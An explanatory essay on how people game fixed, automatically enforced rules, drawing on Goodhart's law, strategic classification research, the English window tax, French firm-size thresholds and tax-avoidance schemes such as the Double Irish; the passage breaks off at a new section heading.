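# How fixed, automatically enforced rules are gamed by the people they govern

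## The question, and what is being held fixed

People who make a rule usually want some result, and they write a test that stands in for it. A tax office wants revenue, so it defines income. A clean-air agency wants cleaner air in the streets, so it limits what a vehicle may emit during a laboratory test. Some of the people governed by the rule learn to pass the test without delivering the result. Lawyers, economists and computer scientists have studied this, mostly under different names. A narrower question is what happens over a long time when nobody can amend the rule and its enforcer never changes.

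Suppose a town lives off a lake, and its boats take 1,000 tonnes of fish a year, more than the lake can replace. The council forbids any boat longer than eight metres to leave the harbour. It builds a gate that measures every hull, and it makes the rule impossible for later councils to amend. In the first year the big boats stay ashore and the catch drops to 600 tonnes. Then a boatbuilder launches a boat 7.9 metres long, almost as wide as it is long and twice as deep as the old ones, and others copy it. Ten years later the catch is back up to 980 tonnes, even though the gate has never let an illegal boat through.

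### Purpose, wording and interpretation

The purpose of a rule is the result its makers wanted, here a catch that the lake can sustain. The wording is the test the enforcer applies, whether legal text, a formula or code. Interpretation is how the enforcer reads the wording in a given case, for instance whether a platform bolted to the stern counts towards a boat's length. Each of these can stay fixed while the others change. Judges can reinterpret a constitution without changing its wording, and a regulator can redraft a rule every year while keeping the same purpose for decades.

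A fixed rule is one whose wording nobody can change, whatever happens. Under automatic enforcement, the enforcer applies that wording to every case it can observe, without discretion or exceptions. It cannot judge what it does not observe. The gate, for example, measures hulls but does not detect anything that happens out on the water.

In the lake town, the council still wants fish in the lake, the limit is still eight metres, and the gate still measures the same way, but the boats have changed. A fisherman who scraps his big boat and catches less does what the council hoped for. One who builds the wide boat is gaming the rule, which means changing his conduct to satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose. A third, who pays a technician to make the gate read ten metres as eight, is evading the rule, because he breaks its wording and hides the breach. If a human harbour master slowly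 stopped counting stern platforms because he liked the fishermen, that would be enforcer drift, a change over time in what the enforcer wants or how it reads the rule. Better inspection helps against evasion and a more constant enforcer cures drift, but neither stops fishermen from building the wide boat.

A loophole is an action that a rule's wording permits but its purpose would forbid. Lawyers use the term creative compliance for gaming that works through legal form, as when a fisherman hinges two six-metre hulls together and registers them as two boats. Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity into a legal category or jurisdiction that regulates the same activity more lightly, as when he moors a twelve-metre boat in the next town, which has no gate. The line between gaming and evasion can blur, because somebody who reads "boat" differently will say that the hinged hulls break the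 rule. Under automatic enforcement, any boat that gets through the gate counts as compliant, whichever reading is right.

### Why a general wording always misses

The council could have improved its rule by limiting width too, but the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gives a reason to think that any rule leaves some gap. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) describes a rule as an entrenched generalization. For example, lawmakers who want only responsible people to drive set the minimum age at sixteen. Some fifteen-year-olds would drive well, so the rule is over-inclusive, and some adults drive badly, so it is also under-inclusive. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule shuts out a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, admits bears and pigs.

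A decision-maker can respond to the mismatch by treating the rule's wording as a rule of thumb and deciding according to the reason behind it, which Schauer calls particularistic decision-making. Or she can apply the wording even where it gives the wrong result, and in Schauer's view she is following a rule only if she does this. He places the two approaches on a continuum, where the most rule-like decisions use large categories and apply them without reconsidering their justifications. A fixed, automatically enforced rule is at that end of the continuum. DeCew points out in her review of Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that he does not regard the mismatch as a defect. It raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it, though a fixed rule can't be revised.

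When a rule forbids something, people can exploit its under-inclusion, while its over-inclusion causes hardship, as for the retired couple with an 8.2-metre sailing boat and no fishing rod. If the rule instead grants something, such as a subsidy or an exemption, over-inclusion is what people can exploit. Schauer suggests tentatively that letting the guide dog in takes less authority than stretching the ban to cover bears. If he is right, even officials who have discretion will find it easier to relieve hardship than to close a loophole.

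H.L.A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, explains why even careful drafting cannot settle every case in advance. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he observes that lawmakers do not know all the facts the future will bring, and so have not fully decided what they want. A council that bans vehicles from the park has cars and buses in mind. When a child turns up with an electric toy car, the council has yet to choose between quiet and the child's pleasure. Hart calls the resulting uncertainty at the edges of general words "open texture". If the world had only a finite number of features, and lawmakers knew all of them and every way they could combine, a rule could provide for everything in advance.

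A lawmaker can remove the uncertainty by freezing a rule's meaning, that is, by picking some features of the plain case and declaring them necessary and sufficient. The harbour gate applies a rule frozen in this way. Hart thought the certainty was not worth it, because freezing settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". He objected chiefly that frozen rules catch cases everyone would rather exempt, but they also permanently exempt anything that lacks a chosen feature.

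Rules can have loopholes even where their words are clear. Hart's contemporary Lon Fuller asked how the park rule applies to a military truck, in perfect working order, that a group of patriots wants to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) treats the example as a challenge to the idea that language alone determines even a rule's clear core. The wide boat is the reverse case. It undoubtedly measures 7.9 metres, and a fisherman about to spend his savings on a hull will prefer that certainty to an argument about stern platforms.

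### Goodhart's law and the agent who moves second

Economists encountered the gap between test and purpose in monetary policy. In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical relationships involving money had become unreliable, and that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the quantities that central banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he proposed a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". By his own account, reposted in 2018 as *goodharts law*, he intended it as a humorous, throwaway line. Keith Hoskin reworded it as the better-known "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made popular (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*).

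Goodhart's sentence leaves open who or what does the breaking. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: a high score reflects the goal plus noise, so whoever selects high scores also selects noise.
- Extremal: the measure tracked the goal in the ordinary range, and extreme scores lie outside that range.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal.
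- Adversarial: an agent with different goals breaks it.

Their model starts with a set of possible states of the world. The regulator has a goal G, which gives every state s a value G(s), but knows too little to act on G directly. So the regulator picks a metric M and a threshold c, and permits exactly those states in which M(s) ≥ c, which is already a pass-or-fail rule. On the lake, G is the amount of fish left in the water, M is the negative of the hull's length, and c is −8.

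Now add an agent with a goal of its own, G_A, who selects states by a metric M_A. The agent chooses M_A after seeing the regulator's metric, M_R. In the simplest version:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

X stands for whatever raises the score without serving the regulator's goal, G_R. A toy case shows how the regulator's own filter can help the agent. Let G_R be 0 in every state, let X and G_A each be either +1 or −1, and set c at 1. The agent favours states where M_A equals 1, which means that X and G_A are both +1 or both −1. The regulator then discards every state where X is −1. This leaves the state the agent wanted, with X and G_A both +1, and it passes only because of X. The agent's metric has no correlation with the agent's goal across all four combinations, but the metric and the goal are identical among the states that pass. For normally distributed X, Manheim and Garrabrant state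 that the correlation is zero over all states and positive over the part that the regulator selects. Strictly, the zero requires that X average zero and be independent of G_A.

Most rules also come with penalties or rewards, so the people they govern care about the metric directly. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as the agent's old goal plus the metric, M_R. The agent then looks for another cause, Y, that raises the metric and that the regulator ignored because it was constant or invisible when the regulator studied the system. Hull width is such a Y. Length was a decent guide to how much fish a boat could carry while boats kept their traditional proportions, and nobody had a reason to change those proportions until the gate went up.

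How much damage follows depends on how the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the measure as the goal plus an independent discrepancy and study the highest scorers. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the correlation between measure and goal fades extremely slowly. If the distribution has a thick enough tail, meaning huge discrepancies are not very rare, the correlation can turn negative, and pushing the measure further harms the goal. They estimate that selecting the top 1% safely in the thick-tailed case requires a correlation of about 0.99995 between measure and goal.

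These results do not settle what happens to a fixed rule. The pressure in them grows because somebody keeps raising the threshold, whereas the harbour limit stays permanently at eight metres, so any growing pressure has to come from fishermen searching among the boats that pass. Majka and El-Mhamdi, who extend the mathematics to discrepancies that depend on the goal, say they have not yet considered adversarial players. Goodhart's law therefore gives a reason to expect some loss, but not yet to expect that the loss grows with the years.

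### An enforcer that does not drift

For most of history, an unchanging enforcer was only hypothetical, because officials retire or take bribes and their successors reinterpret the rules. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. One of the paper's example goals is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. The paper does not predict that anyone will build such institutions.

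Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any unwanted internal drift. If it keeps many copies of its data, the chance that random local damage corrupts the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies, and similar redundancy protects computation with manageable overhead. An AI system could still change its values as it learns, even with perfect storage. So the institution would often reset its systems to a well-tested state, consult fresh copies on hard decisions, and let many copies with slightly different backgrounds vote, which removes whatever drift is effectively random.

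All of this concerns the enforcer. The paper's later sections do consider the rest of the population, but as possible rebels who might build weapons of mass destruction, set up a rival power or escape into space. They do not consider subjects who obey every word of a rule and defeat its purpose, and the devices against drift would not stop such people. Voting corrects errors that differ from copy to copy, but a thousand copies of the harbour gate would all treat the wide boat the same way. The paper suggests that a system guarding against weapons of mass destruction might not need to handle every edge case as its creators would have, so long as it stops the egregious ones. That is reasonable if edge cases turn up by chance, but much less so if people who profit from them go looking for them.

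The institution they describe preserves a goal rather than the exact wording of a rule. It could correct mistakes it noticed, and its freshly started AI judges could consider what the goal requires in a new situation. A fixed rule with an incorruptible enforcer is cruder but easier to build.

### The argument for hollowing out

The case that such a rule must fail progressively runs in four steps.

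1. Wording and purpose come apart somewhere.
2. The governed gain by moving there.
3. Their methods spread, and nobody ever closes them.
4. New methods keep appearing.

If all four hold, the rule goes on losing its effect while everyone obeys it. Schauer and Hart make it hard to deny that a rule's wording and purpose separate, though how far they do varies a great deal. Hart remarks that a rule against killing works well because so few circumstances ever outweigh the killing. The claim that the governed gain is an economic one, and it can be false. A wide boat costs money and may roll badly in a storm, and if those drawbacks outweigh the value of the extra fish, nobody builds one. The spread of methods depends on who can copy them and at what price. The methods remain available because the rule is fixed and no council can add a limit on width. The word "progressively" depends mostly on the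 supply of new methods. If no new ones appear, the rule loses only the effect that the known methods can remove and keeps the rest indefinitely.

Hollowing out is the growing loss of a rule's effect on its purpose while measured compliance stays high. It can be written as a quantity. Let E(t) be the difference that the rule makes to its purpose in year t, compared with having no rule, and let E(0) be that difference when people first complied. Then

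H(t) = 1 − E(t)/E(0)

is the share of the original effect that has gone, with compliance near 100% throughout. On the lake the rule at first kept 400 tonnes of fish a year in the water. If the boats would still take 1,000 tonnes without it, the rule now saves 20, and H is 95%. H can pass 100% when a rule ends up doing harm, as in the (possibly legendary) story that Manheim and Garrabrant repeat about colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

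Nobody directly observes what would happen without the rule, which makes the comparison difficult. If half the fishermen had moved to the city, the boats might take only 620 tonnes without any rule. A rule that held them to 600 would then also save just 20, and H would again be 95% although nobody had gamed anything. So a fall in E counts as hollowing out only if people's adaptation to the rule's wording caused it. Showing that takes evidence about the catch and the boats as well as the gate's log, which records full compliance in every one of these cases.

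## Moving across a fixed threshold

The eight-metre limit on the lake is a cut-off on a measured quantity, the simplest test a rule can apply. If everyone knows how much effort or money it takes to change the measured quantity, we can predict with simple arithmetic how people will respond to a cut-off. For example, a school that wants children who will do well might notice that children from homes with at least 50 books usually do, and admit exactly those children. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses a similar example, in which parents buy an attic full of unread books.

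Say that a place at the school is worth 10 to any family and that a book costs 1. A family with x books has to buy t − x more to reach a cut-off of t. If each book costs k and the place is worth b, the family buys them when

k(t − x) ≤ b, or equivalently x ≥ t − b/k.

With t = 50, b = 10 and k = 1, every family with 40 books or more gets its child in. Those with 40 to 49 buy just enough to reach 50. A family with 39 would have to spend 11 on a place worth 10, so it doesn't buy any. Every admitted family has at least 50 books when the inspector visits, but the school has let in children it meant to refuse.

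Now suppose the headmaster anticipates this and sets the cut-off at 60. By the same formula, families pass if they started with 50 or more books, which is the group he wanted. He can leave the cut-off at 60 permanently. But a family that started with 52 books, and so already deserved a place, has to buy eight more to pass.

### Setting the cut-off with the response in mind

Computer scientists call this subject strategic classification. Hardt and colleagues describe it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury knows who truly qualifies, how common each kind of person is and how much effort or money people need to change their features. Jury publishes a rule, and Contestant reads it and may then spend that effort or money to alter his features before Jury applies it. Jury's score is the share of people whom the rule sorts correctly, judged by what they were before any changes.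 This is what economists call a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits before the other responds, and a rule that nobody can amend makes that commitment very firm.

Most real tests look at more than one feature. Hardt and colleagues show that this matters less than it seems if costs are "separable", meaning that

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

is the cost of moving from state x to state y. In the plainest case each state has a price, and moving costs the difference between the two prices, or nothing if the new state is cheaper. Contestant then looks only for the cheapest state that passes. If the school also accepted any home with a piano, and families could sell books to buy one, the rule would in effect admit everybody who owned a piano's worth of books. However elaborate the test, Jury could do equally well with a single cut-off on price. The best cut-off lies above the intended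 line by the value of getting in, as 60 lies above 50. (Hardt and colleagues assume that someone who would only break even stays put, so their version of the family with 40 books would not buy any.)

Separability is a convenient assumption, but a family can't really exchange its library for a piano without loss, because second-hand books sell for less than they cost new. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls separability a "strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement". Hardt and colleagues prove that without it, finding a rule close to the best possible one can be NP-hard, which means that no known method does it in a reasonable time for large problems.

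Even where the designer can find the best cut-off, somebody has to pay for it. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that people who truly qualify would have to bear in order to pass. For the school, assume one family at each whole number of books:

| Cut-off | Families pass from | Unqualified families admitted | Spent by unqualified families | Spent by qualified families |
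|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 books | 10 | 55 | 0 |
| 55 | 45 books | 5 | 40 | 15 |
| 60 | 50 books | 0 | 0 | 55 |

The families spend 55 in every row because they are spread evenly. Raising the cut-off shifts the spending from unqualified families to qualified ones. A cut-off of 65 would be worse still, because it would turn away the qualified families with 50 to 54 books.

Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. They assume that getting a better score always takes more work and that getting a worse one takes none. Raising the cut-off then increases accuracy up to a point and reduces it after that, but never reduces the burden. Any cut-off that is more accurate than the naive one also imposes a greater burden. They conclude that a designer who cares about both accuracy and burden will often want an intermediate cut-off, like the 55 in the table. They also show that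 the burden can be greater for disadvantaged groups, and that this gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate. If poor families paid 2 for each book, a cut-off of 60 would exclude those with 50 to 54 books but admit richer families with the same number.

### What the designer has to know

The headmaster could choose 60 only because he knew that no family would buy more than ten books. Suppose half the families have an uncle in the book trade and pay 0.5 a book. Then no single cut-off works for both groups. At 60, families with an uncle get in with 40 books of their own, while the others still need 50. A cut-off of 70 would make families with an uncle own 50, but it would shut out other families with 50 to 59.

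*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a designer who knows neither people's true features nor their costs, which may differ from person to person. People arrive one at a time, and the designer learns from their responses, aiming to do about as well, on average, as the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. Once the makers of a rule freeze its wording, they can no longer learn this way, so they would have to run any trials beforehand.

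A rough estimate of what people lose by gaming a rule may still be useful. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using an approximate model of what spammers lose when they alter a message. They report that the method beat a standard classifier even when the model was significantly wrong and spammers did only a little gaming.

The headmaster must also know whether the extra books do any good. Jury's score is based on people's original features, so it treats every change as worthless. But if a family reads the ten books it bought, its child may do as well as one from a home that always had 50. The cut-off of 50 would then be right, and a cut-off of 60 would exclude families who were willing to improve. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) points to separate research, by Kleinberg and Raghavan and by Alon and colleagues,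 on rules that lead people to put their effort to good use. How well a fixed rule works depends largely on whether the easiest way to pass also serves the rule's purpose, which buying unread books and building a wide boat do not.

### The window tax

Householders in eighteenth-century England also bricked up windows to get below a tax threshold. William III introduced the window tax in 1696, and Parliament did not repeal it until 1851. It was meant to tax people according to their wealth, using windows as a sign of what a house was worth. An assessor could count windows from the street, while collectors of an earlier tax on hearths had to come indoors, which people resented. Adam Smith objected that a country house renting for £10 might have more windows than a London house renting for £500.

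From 1747, houses with nine windows or fewer were exempt from the window tax, while those with 10 to 14 were taxed 6 pence for every window, including the first nine. The tenth window therefore cost 60 pence, or 5 shillings, when the average income was a little under £20 a year. Economists call such a threshold a notch because the total tax jumps when it is crossed. At a kink, by contrast, such as the edge of an income-tax bracket, only the rate on the next pound changes. An owner with 13 windows could save 78 pence by bricking up four of them, and would do so if he valued the light at less than that.

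Oates and Schwab (2015), in *The Window Tax*, collected local tax records for 496 homes from 1747 to 1757, most of them in the market town of Ludlow. The rate per window rose again at 15 windows and at 20. If owners were responding to the tax, too many houses should have had 9, 14 or 19 windows:

| Tax step | Two windows below | One window below | At the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 windows | 4.2% of homes | 18.8% | 4.2% |
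| 15 windows | 6.0% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 20 windows | 3.4% | 6.5% | 1.0% |

This crowding on the favourable side of a threshold is called bunching. It moved when the threshold moved. In 1761 Parliament began to tax houses with eight or nine windows. Among 170 houses from the next few years, 27.4% had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0% in the earlier sample. The later houses were in Wiltshire and Hampshire, so some of the difference may be regional. But only 2.9% of them had eight windows, and a regional preference is unlikely to explain such a large gap between seven and eight.

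Oates and Schwab also estimated the excess burden, which is the loss to taxpayers beyond the money the government collects. They simulated 1,000 households, tuned to resemble the real sample. In the simulation, the tax cut the average number of windows from 16.2 to 14.1, and the excess burden came to 13.4% of revenue. For households that had stopped just short of a step, the excess burden was 62% of what they paid. Households with nine windows paid no window tax, so their whole burden was the loss of light and air. These figures depend on an estimate of how reluctant people were to give up windows, which Oates and Schwab say they have no evidence to check.

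That reluctance also limited the gaming. Half a century after the tax began, the average house in the sample still had 14.1 windows, well above the first tax threshold. But Parliament kept changing the rates, so the effect of a single permanent schedule over 150 years is unknown.

### French firms with 49 employees

French labour law imposes many duties on a firm once it reaches 50 employees, including setting up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the effect using tax records from 1995 to 2007, mainly those of about 200,000 manufacturing firms. In these records, the number of firms peaks at 49 employees and falls sharply at 50.

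To measure bunching, a researcher must estimate what the distribution would have looked like without the threshold. For the window tax, a comparison with neighbouring window counts is enough. Garicano and colleagues rely on the finding that, in many countries, the number of firms with n employees is roughly proportional to n^(−β), which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. The French line has a bulge just below 50 employees and a valley just above, then continues at about the same slope but lower down. In their model, the bulge comes from firms that stay small to escape the duties, and the line is lower above the threshold because firms that accept the duties face higher labour costs and employ fewer people.

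From these features Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimate ranges from 0.7% to 5.9% depending on how quickly they assume that returns diminish as a firm grows. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The larger figure depends heavily on unemployment caused by rigid wages. With flexible wages, nearly all of the loss is what firms spend on the duties, which the calculation treats as pure waste. The distortion of firm sizes accounts for only 0.02% of GDP. So even if these estimates are right, most of the loss they measure does not come from gaming.

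Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, doubt that most of these firms were really that small. Employers themselves declare the headcount in the tax records. When Askenazy and colleagues recalculated it from social security records, which list every job, the peak at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring too few employees rose from about 50% to about 70% as the recalculated headcount approached 50. Understatement by exactly one employee jumped among firms with 50, by exactly two among firms with 51, and so on, a pattern that random errors in the recalculated figures would not produce. Traces of it appeared even more than 20 employees above the threshold.

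The false figures also seem to have helped firms avoid works councils. The share of firms with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% where the declared size reached 50, but did not jump where the rebuilt size reached 50. This is odd, because the law on works councils used a full-time-equivalent measure, not the headcount in the tax return. Askenazy and colleagues explain that the legal measure was hard to calculate and verify, and that a wrong headcount on a tax return generally carried no penalty because it did not affect the tax.

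Garicano and colleagues thought false reporting was unlikely to matter much. They pointed to the 2,190 inspectors the state employed in 2009, and to rises in investment per worker and hours worked near the threshold, which firms had no reason to fake. They also found a similar labour cost using social security data, because their estimate depends mainly on the lower line beyond 50. Some firms may well have held back from hiring, but the pattern of understatement makes the peak at 49 poor evidence that they did, and much of what looked like gaming was evasion. France has since softened the thresholds in a 2019 law whose supporters cited this line of research.

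### What bunching cannot show

A pile-up in the records may therefore come from changed conduct or from false measurement. Oates and Schwab cite the records of French conscripts, which contain too few men just above 1.57 metres, the minimum height for the Imperial army, and too many just below it. The men could not have made themselves shorter, so the measurements must have been false. The window records are harder to interpret, because before 1747 owners often boarded up windows until the collector had left. Parliament then imposed a fine of 20 shillings for each window reopened without notice, at least 20 times the tax on it, which is why Oates and Schwab trust the later records more.

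Even a genuine pile-up at the cut-off does not show whether a rule is failing. With a cut-off of 50, the school's inspector finds eleven families with exactly 50 books and none with 40 to 49. With a cut-off of 60, he finds eleven with exactly 60 and none with 50 to 59. The two graphs have the same shape, but ten of the eleven families in the first should not have got in, while all eleven in the second should have. To tell the two cases apart, the school needs to know how the children do afterwards. Finding out whether gaming is growing requires observing the same threshold over several years, as with Colombia's poverty score.

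In every new intake, all the families just short of the cut-off of 60 game the rule. They spend another 55 each year on unread books, and the school still admits exactly the children it wanted. The rule serves its purpose as well as it did in the first year, so H, the share of its original effect that has been lost, stays at zero. Gaming that the designer foresaw makes a rule costly but does not necessarily make it decay.

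The result holds only while b/k, the number of books a family is willing to buy, stays at ten. If the price of a book halves, families with 40 books get in again, and nobody can raise the cut-off to stop them. If the price doubles, qualified families with 50 to 54 books no longer get in. A single fall in price weakens the rule once. The rule keeps getting weaker only if passing keeps getting cheaper, either because book prices keep falling or because families keep finding cheaper things that the inspector has to count as books.

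## Changing the legal form and keeping the substance

A householder who bricked up a window to save tax also lost the daylight. Lawyers can often find their clients a way to avoid a tax while giving up less. When Britain put value added tax (VAT) on household fuel, some institutions, including university residences, avoided it by selling their boilers to a separate company. The boilers stayed in the basement, and the students had hot water as before. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the VAT as a business could, and sold the institution the hot water, which carried no VAT.

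McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, uses the boilers as an example of creative compliance, the gaming of a rule through legal form. She draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, some of which she did with Christopher Whelan.

### Precise rules as recipes

McBarnet argues that creative compliance works particularly well where rules are precise, because planners can read the words as "recipes for avoidance". British employers, for example, had to pay national insurance contributions on salaries but not on shares, so some financial firms paid large bonuses in shares that staff could sell at once. The government extended the charge to any payment in a "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". Firms could tell from this wording what was still exempt, and they began paying bonuses in fine wine, which was also easy to sell but did not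 trade on a recognised exchange.

A fixed list of criteria is especially helpful to a planner, who can arrange to fail each one. Under the Companies Act 1985, a parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own accounts. Company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled who sat on B's board. To avoid meeting either test, A would take exactly half the shares and let its bank take the other half. Each would appoint half the directors, but A's directors would have two votes each. If each side appointed two directors, A's could outvote the bank's by four to two, and B's debts stayed out of A's accounts. McBarnet says that household-name companies routinely used such devices, and this one became known as the orphan subsidiary.

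Strict enforcement helped directors justify leaving companies they controlled out of their group accounts. In 1981 prosecutors won a case against directors who had included a company that they effectively controlled but had not fully acquired. The Department of Trade then stated that companies must stick to the specific definitions. Directors with an orphan subsidiary, which they controlled but which fell outside those definitions, could then argue that the law obliged them to leave it out. Under automatic enforcement they would always have that argument and would never need to make it to a judge.

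Creative compliance takes money or know-how, and a willingness to treat the law as material to work on. In *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers* (Cornut St-Pierre, 2019), the main suppliers of schemes are tax specialists at global law and accounting firms, who design them for clients and train the rest of their profession. Designing a scheme costs about the same whether the client is large or small. If a structure costs £1 million a year to run and saves 20 pence on each pound of profit, it pays only for companies with profits above £5 million. A tax rule could therefore remain effective against nearly every taxpayer and still fail to raise most of the money it was meant to.

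### Who decides what the rule was for

All this assumes that everyone knows what the law was meant to do. Picciotto (2007), in *Constructing Compliance*, objects that taxpayers, advisers and officials help to make a rule's meaning through their dealings with one another, so it is not settled in advance. Like Fuller, he holds that even the plainest application of a rule involves a judgement about its purpose. People who disagree about what a tax should achieve may read its central terms differently, and each can sincerely believe that they are complying.

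Picciotto (2004), in the workshop version of the article, illustrates this with company residence. Britain taxed residents on their worldwide income, but no statute defined where a company resides. The courts decided that it resides where its directors exercise "central management and control". In 1906 the House of Lords applied this test to De Beers, a mining company formed under South African law with its mines and head office in Kimberley. It held that the company was resident in Britain because the directors took nearly all the important decisions at meetings in London.

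Companies could also use the test to work out how to leave. Sir William Vestey, whose family firm imported beef from Argentina, moved its headquarters there in 1915 to avoid British wartime tax on the whole business. He later told a royal commission that he wanted only to be on equal terms with foreign competitors. The big Chicago meat companies sold a great deal of beef in Britain and paid almost no British tax. Vestey even proposed a turnover tax on imports, which both he and they would have had to pay. The Inland Revenue saw the family's move as tax avoidance, but Vestey believed he was correcting an unfair tax.

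Picciotto's objection is weaker against a rule that a machine enforces, because no one can negotiate with the machine. If the rule depends on where the board meets, a company whose board meets in Buenos Aires is outside it, whatever Vestey and the Revenue think is fair. But the objection still applies to the word "gaming", which presupposes that the rule has an agreed purpose. Anyone who wants to measure how far a rule has stopped serving its purpose must first decide what that purpose is, and the people under the rule may reject that choice.

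### When rare deals become common

David Weisbach, an American tax scholar, explains in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) how a rule can be reasonable when lawmakers write it and fail afterwards. A simple rule gets common transactions right and some rare ones wrong. Accepting a few mistakes seems sensible because covering the rare transactions would take a lot of extra drafting. But how often people make a particular kind of deal depends partly on how the rule treats it. Once planners notice a rare deal that the rule taxes too lightly, they recast ordinary deals to look like it.

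Suppose a town charges £1,000 on every house sale and defines a sale as a transfer of ownership. Of every 100 buyers, one takes a 999-year lease instead, for personal reasons, and pays nothing. The council loses £1,000 of a possible £100,000 and leaves the wording alone. Then a solicitor points out that a 999-year lease is almost as good as owning the house. Of the other 99 buyers, 60% can switch to a lease for less than £1,000 in fees and inconvenience. The rest cannot, perhaps because their banks refuse to lend on leases.

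The switchers add 59.4 misclassified deals to the original one, so the rule now gets about 60 deals in 100 wrong. Revenue falls from £99,000 to £39,600, so H, the measure of hollowing out, is 60%. To predict this, the council needed to know what it would cost an ordinary buyer to switch, not just the original error rate of 1%.

When people can choose the legal form of a deal, their choices tend to make errors in their favour common and errors against them rare. If the town had accidentally charged double on leases, for example, even the one buyer who preferred a lease might have bought the house outright.

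In this example the damage stops at 60%, because the remaining buyers find it too expensive to switch. It would grow again if banks started accepting leases or solicitors produced a cheap standard form. Weisbach proposes backing up the rules with broad anti-abuse standards, but an enforcer that can follow only the rules' wording cannot apply them.

### The Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich

The best-known tax scheme of this kind, the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", combined rules from several countries and complied with each of them. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) dates it to roughly 2000 to 2020 and lists the laws behind it. Google's version placed a Dutch company between two Irish ones.

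1. **Owning the technology.** The American group placed rights to its technology with Google Ireland Holdings, a company registered in Ireland but managed from Bermuda. Irish law took its residence test from the De Beers case and a British decision of the late 1920s. On that test the company was resident in Bermuda, which has no corporation tax.
2. **Selling to customers.** A second company, Google Ireland Ltd, collected the advertising revenue from outside the United States. Conversable Economist's *Double Irish Dutch Sandwich* (2014) quotes an explanation by the International Monetary Fund of how this works in a country such as Britain. A British company looks after the customers and the group merely reimburses its costs. The Irish company makes the sale, so there is little profit in Britain to tax.
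3. **Paying for the technology.** Google Ireland Ltd owed Irish tax at 12.5% on its profit. But tax law let it deduct the royalties it paid for using the technology, as the law firm Wood LLP explains.
4. **Going through the Netherlands.** Ireland would have charged a withholding tax on royalties sent straight to Bermuda. That tax did not apply to payments to another member of the European Union, according to The Irish Times' *Netherlands is the meat in Google's Irish tax sandwich*. So the royalties went first to a Dutch company, which passed most of the money on to Bermuda. A 2003 EU directive on interest and royalties is among the laws that Fratrič and colleagues list.
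5. **Satisfying the United States.** American law also had rules about payments between related companies. Under the "check-the-box" regulations, in force since 1997, a group could choose to treat certain companies as one. The Journal explains that Google could do this if one Irish company fully owned the other. For American tax, the royalties then became an internal transfer.

Suppose Google Ireland Ltd had £100 left after its other costs and paid £90 of it in royalties. It would owe 12.5% of the remaining £10, or £1.25. Without the royalties it would owe £12.50, or £35 at the American rate of the time, 35%.

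In 2019, the last year it used the double Irish scheme, Google moved more than $75.4 billion out of Ireland, according to an Irish Times report carried in Slashdot's *Google Used 'Double-Irish' To Shift $75.4 Billion in Profits Out of Ireland*. The holding company reported a pretax profit of $13 billion for that year, so much of the rest had presumably built up earlier.

Ireland's Finance Act 2014 ended the scheme. Companies registered in Ireland from 2015 onwards generally counted as resident there, and existing companies had until the end of 2020 to adjust. *New Laws Meant to Close Down Tax Havens and Shut Loopholes* (Sherman, 2020) reports that Google brought ownership of its intellectual property back to the United States. Britain had made registration a test of residence in 1988, after the same case law had let foreigners set up British companies that were not resident in Britain. The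 Irish part of the scheme worked until Ireland changed the law, and nothing suggests that companies would have given it up voluntarily.

The residence test goes back to the De Beers era, but the American option dates only from 1997 and the European directive from 2003. The old wording became more useful to planners because other legislatures had changed their laws. A rule that nobody can amend has the same weakness, because freezing one country's definition of residence doesn't stop its trading partners from changing their laws.

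It is less clear whose purpose the scheme defeated. The United States and the countries where Google's customers lived lost revenue, while Ireland gained offices, jobs and some tax. Cornut St-Pierre notes that states complain about tax avoidance while creating loopholes in their own legislation. A government that benefits from a loophole may be slow to close it, even if it can.

### Equal capital charges for unequal loans

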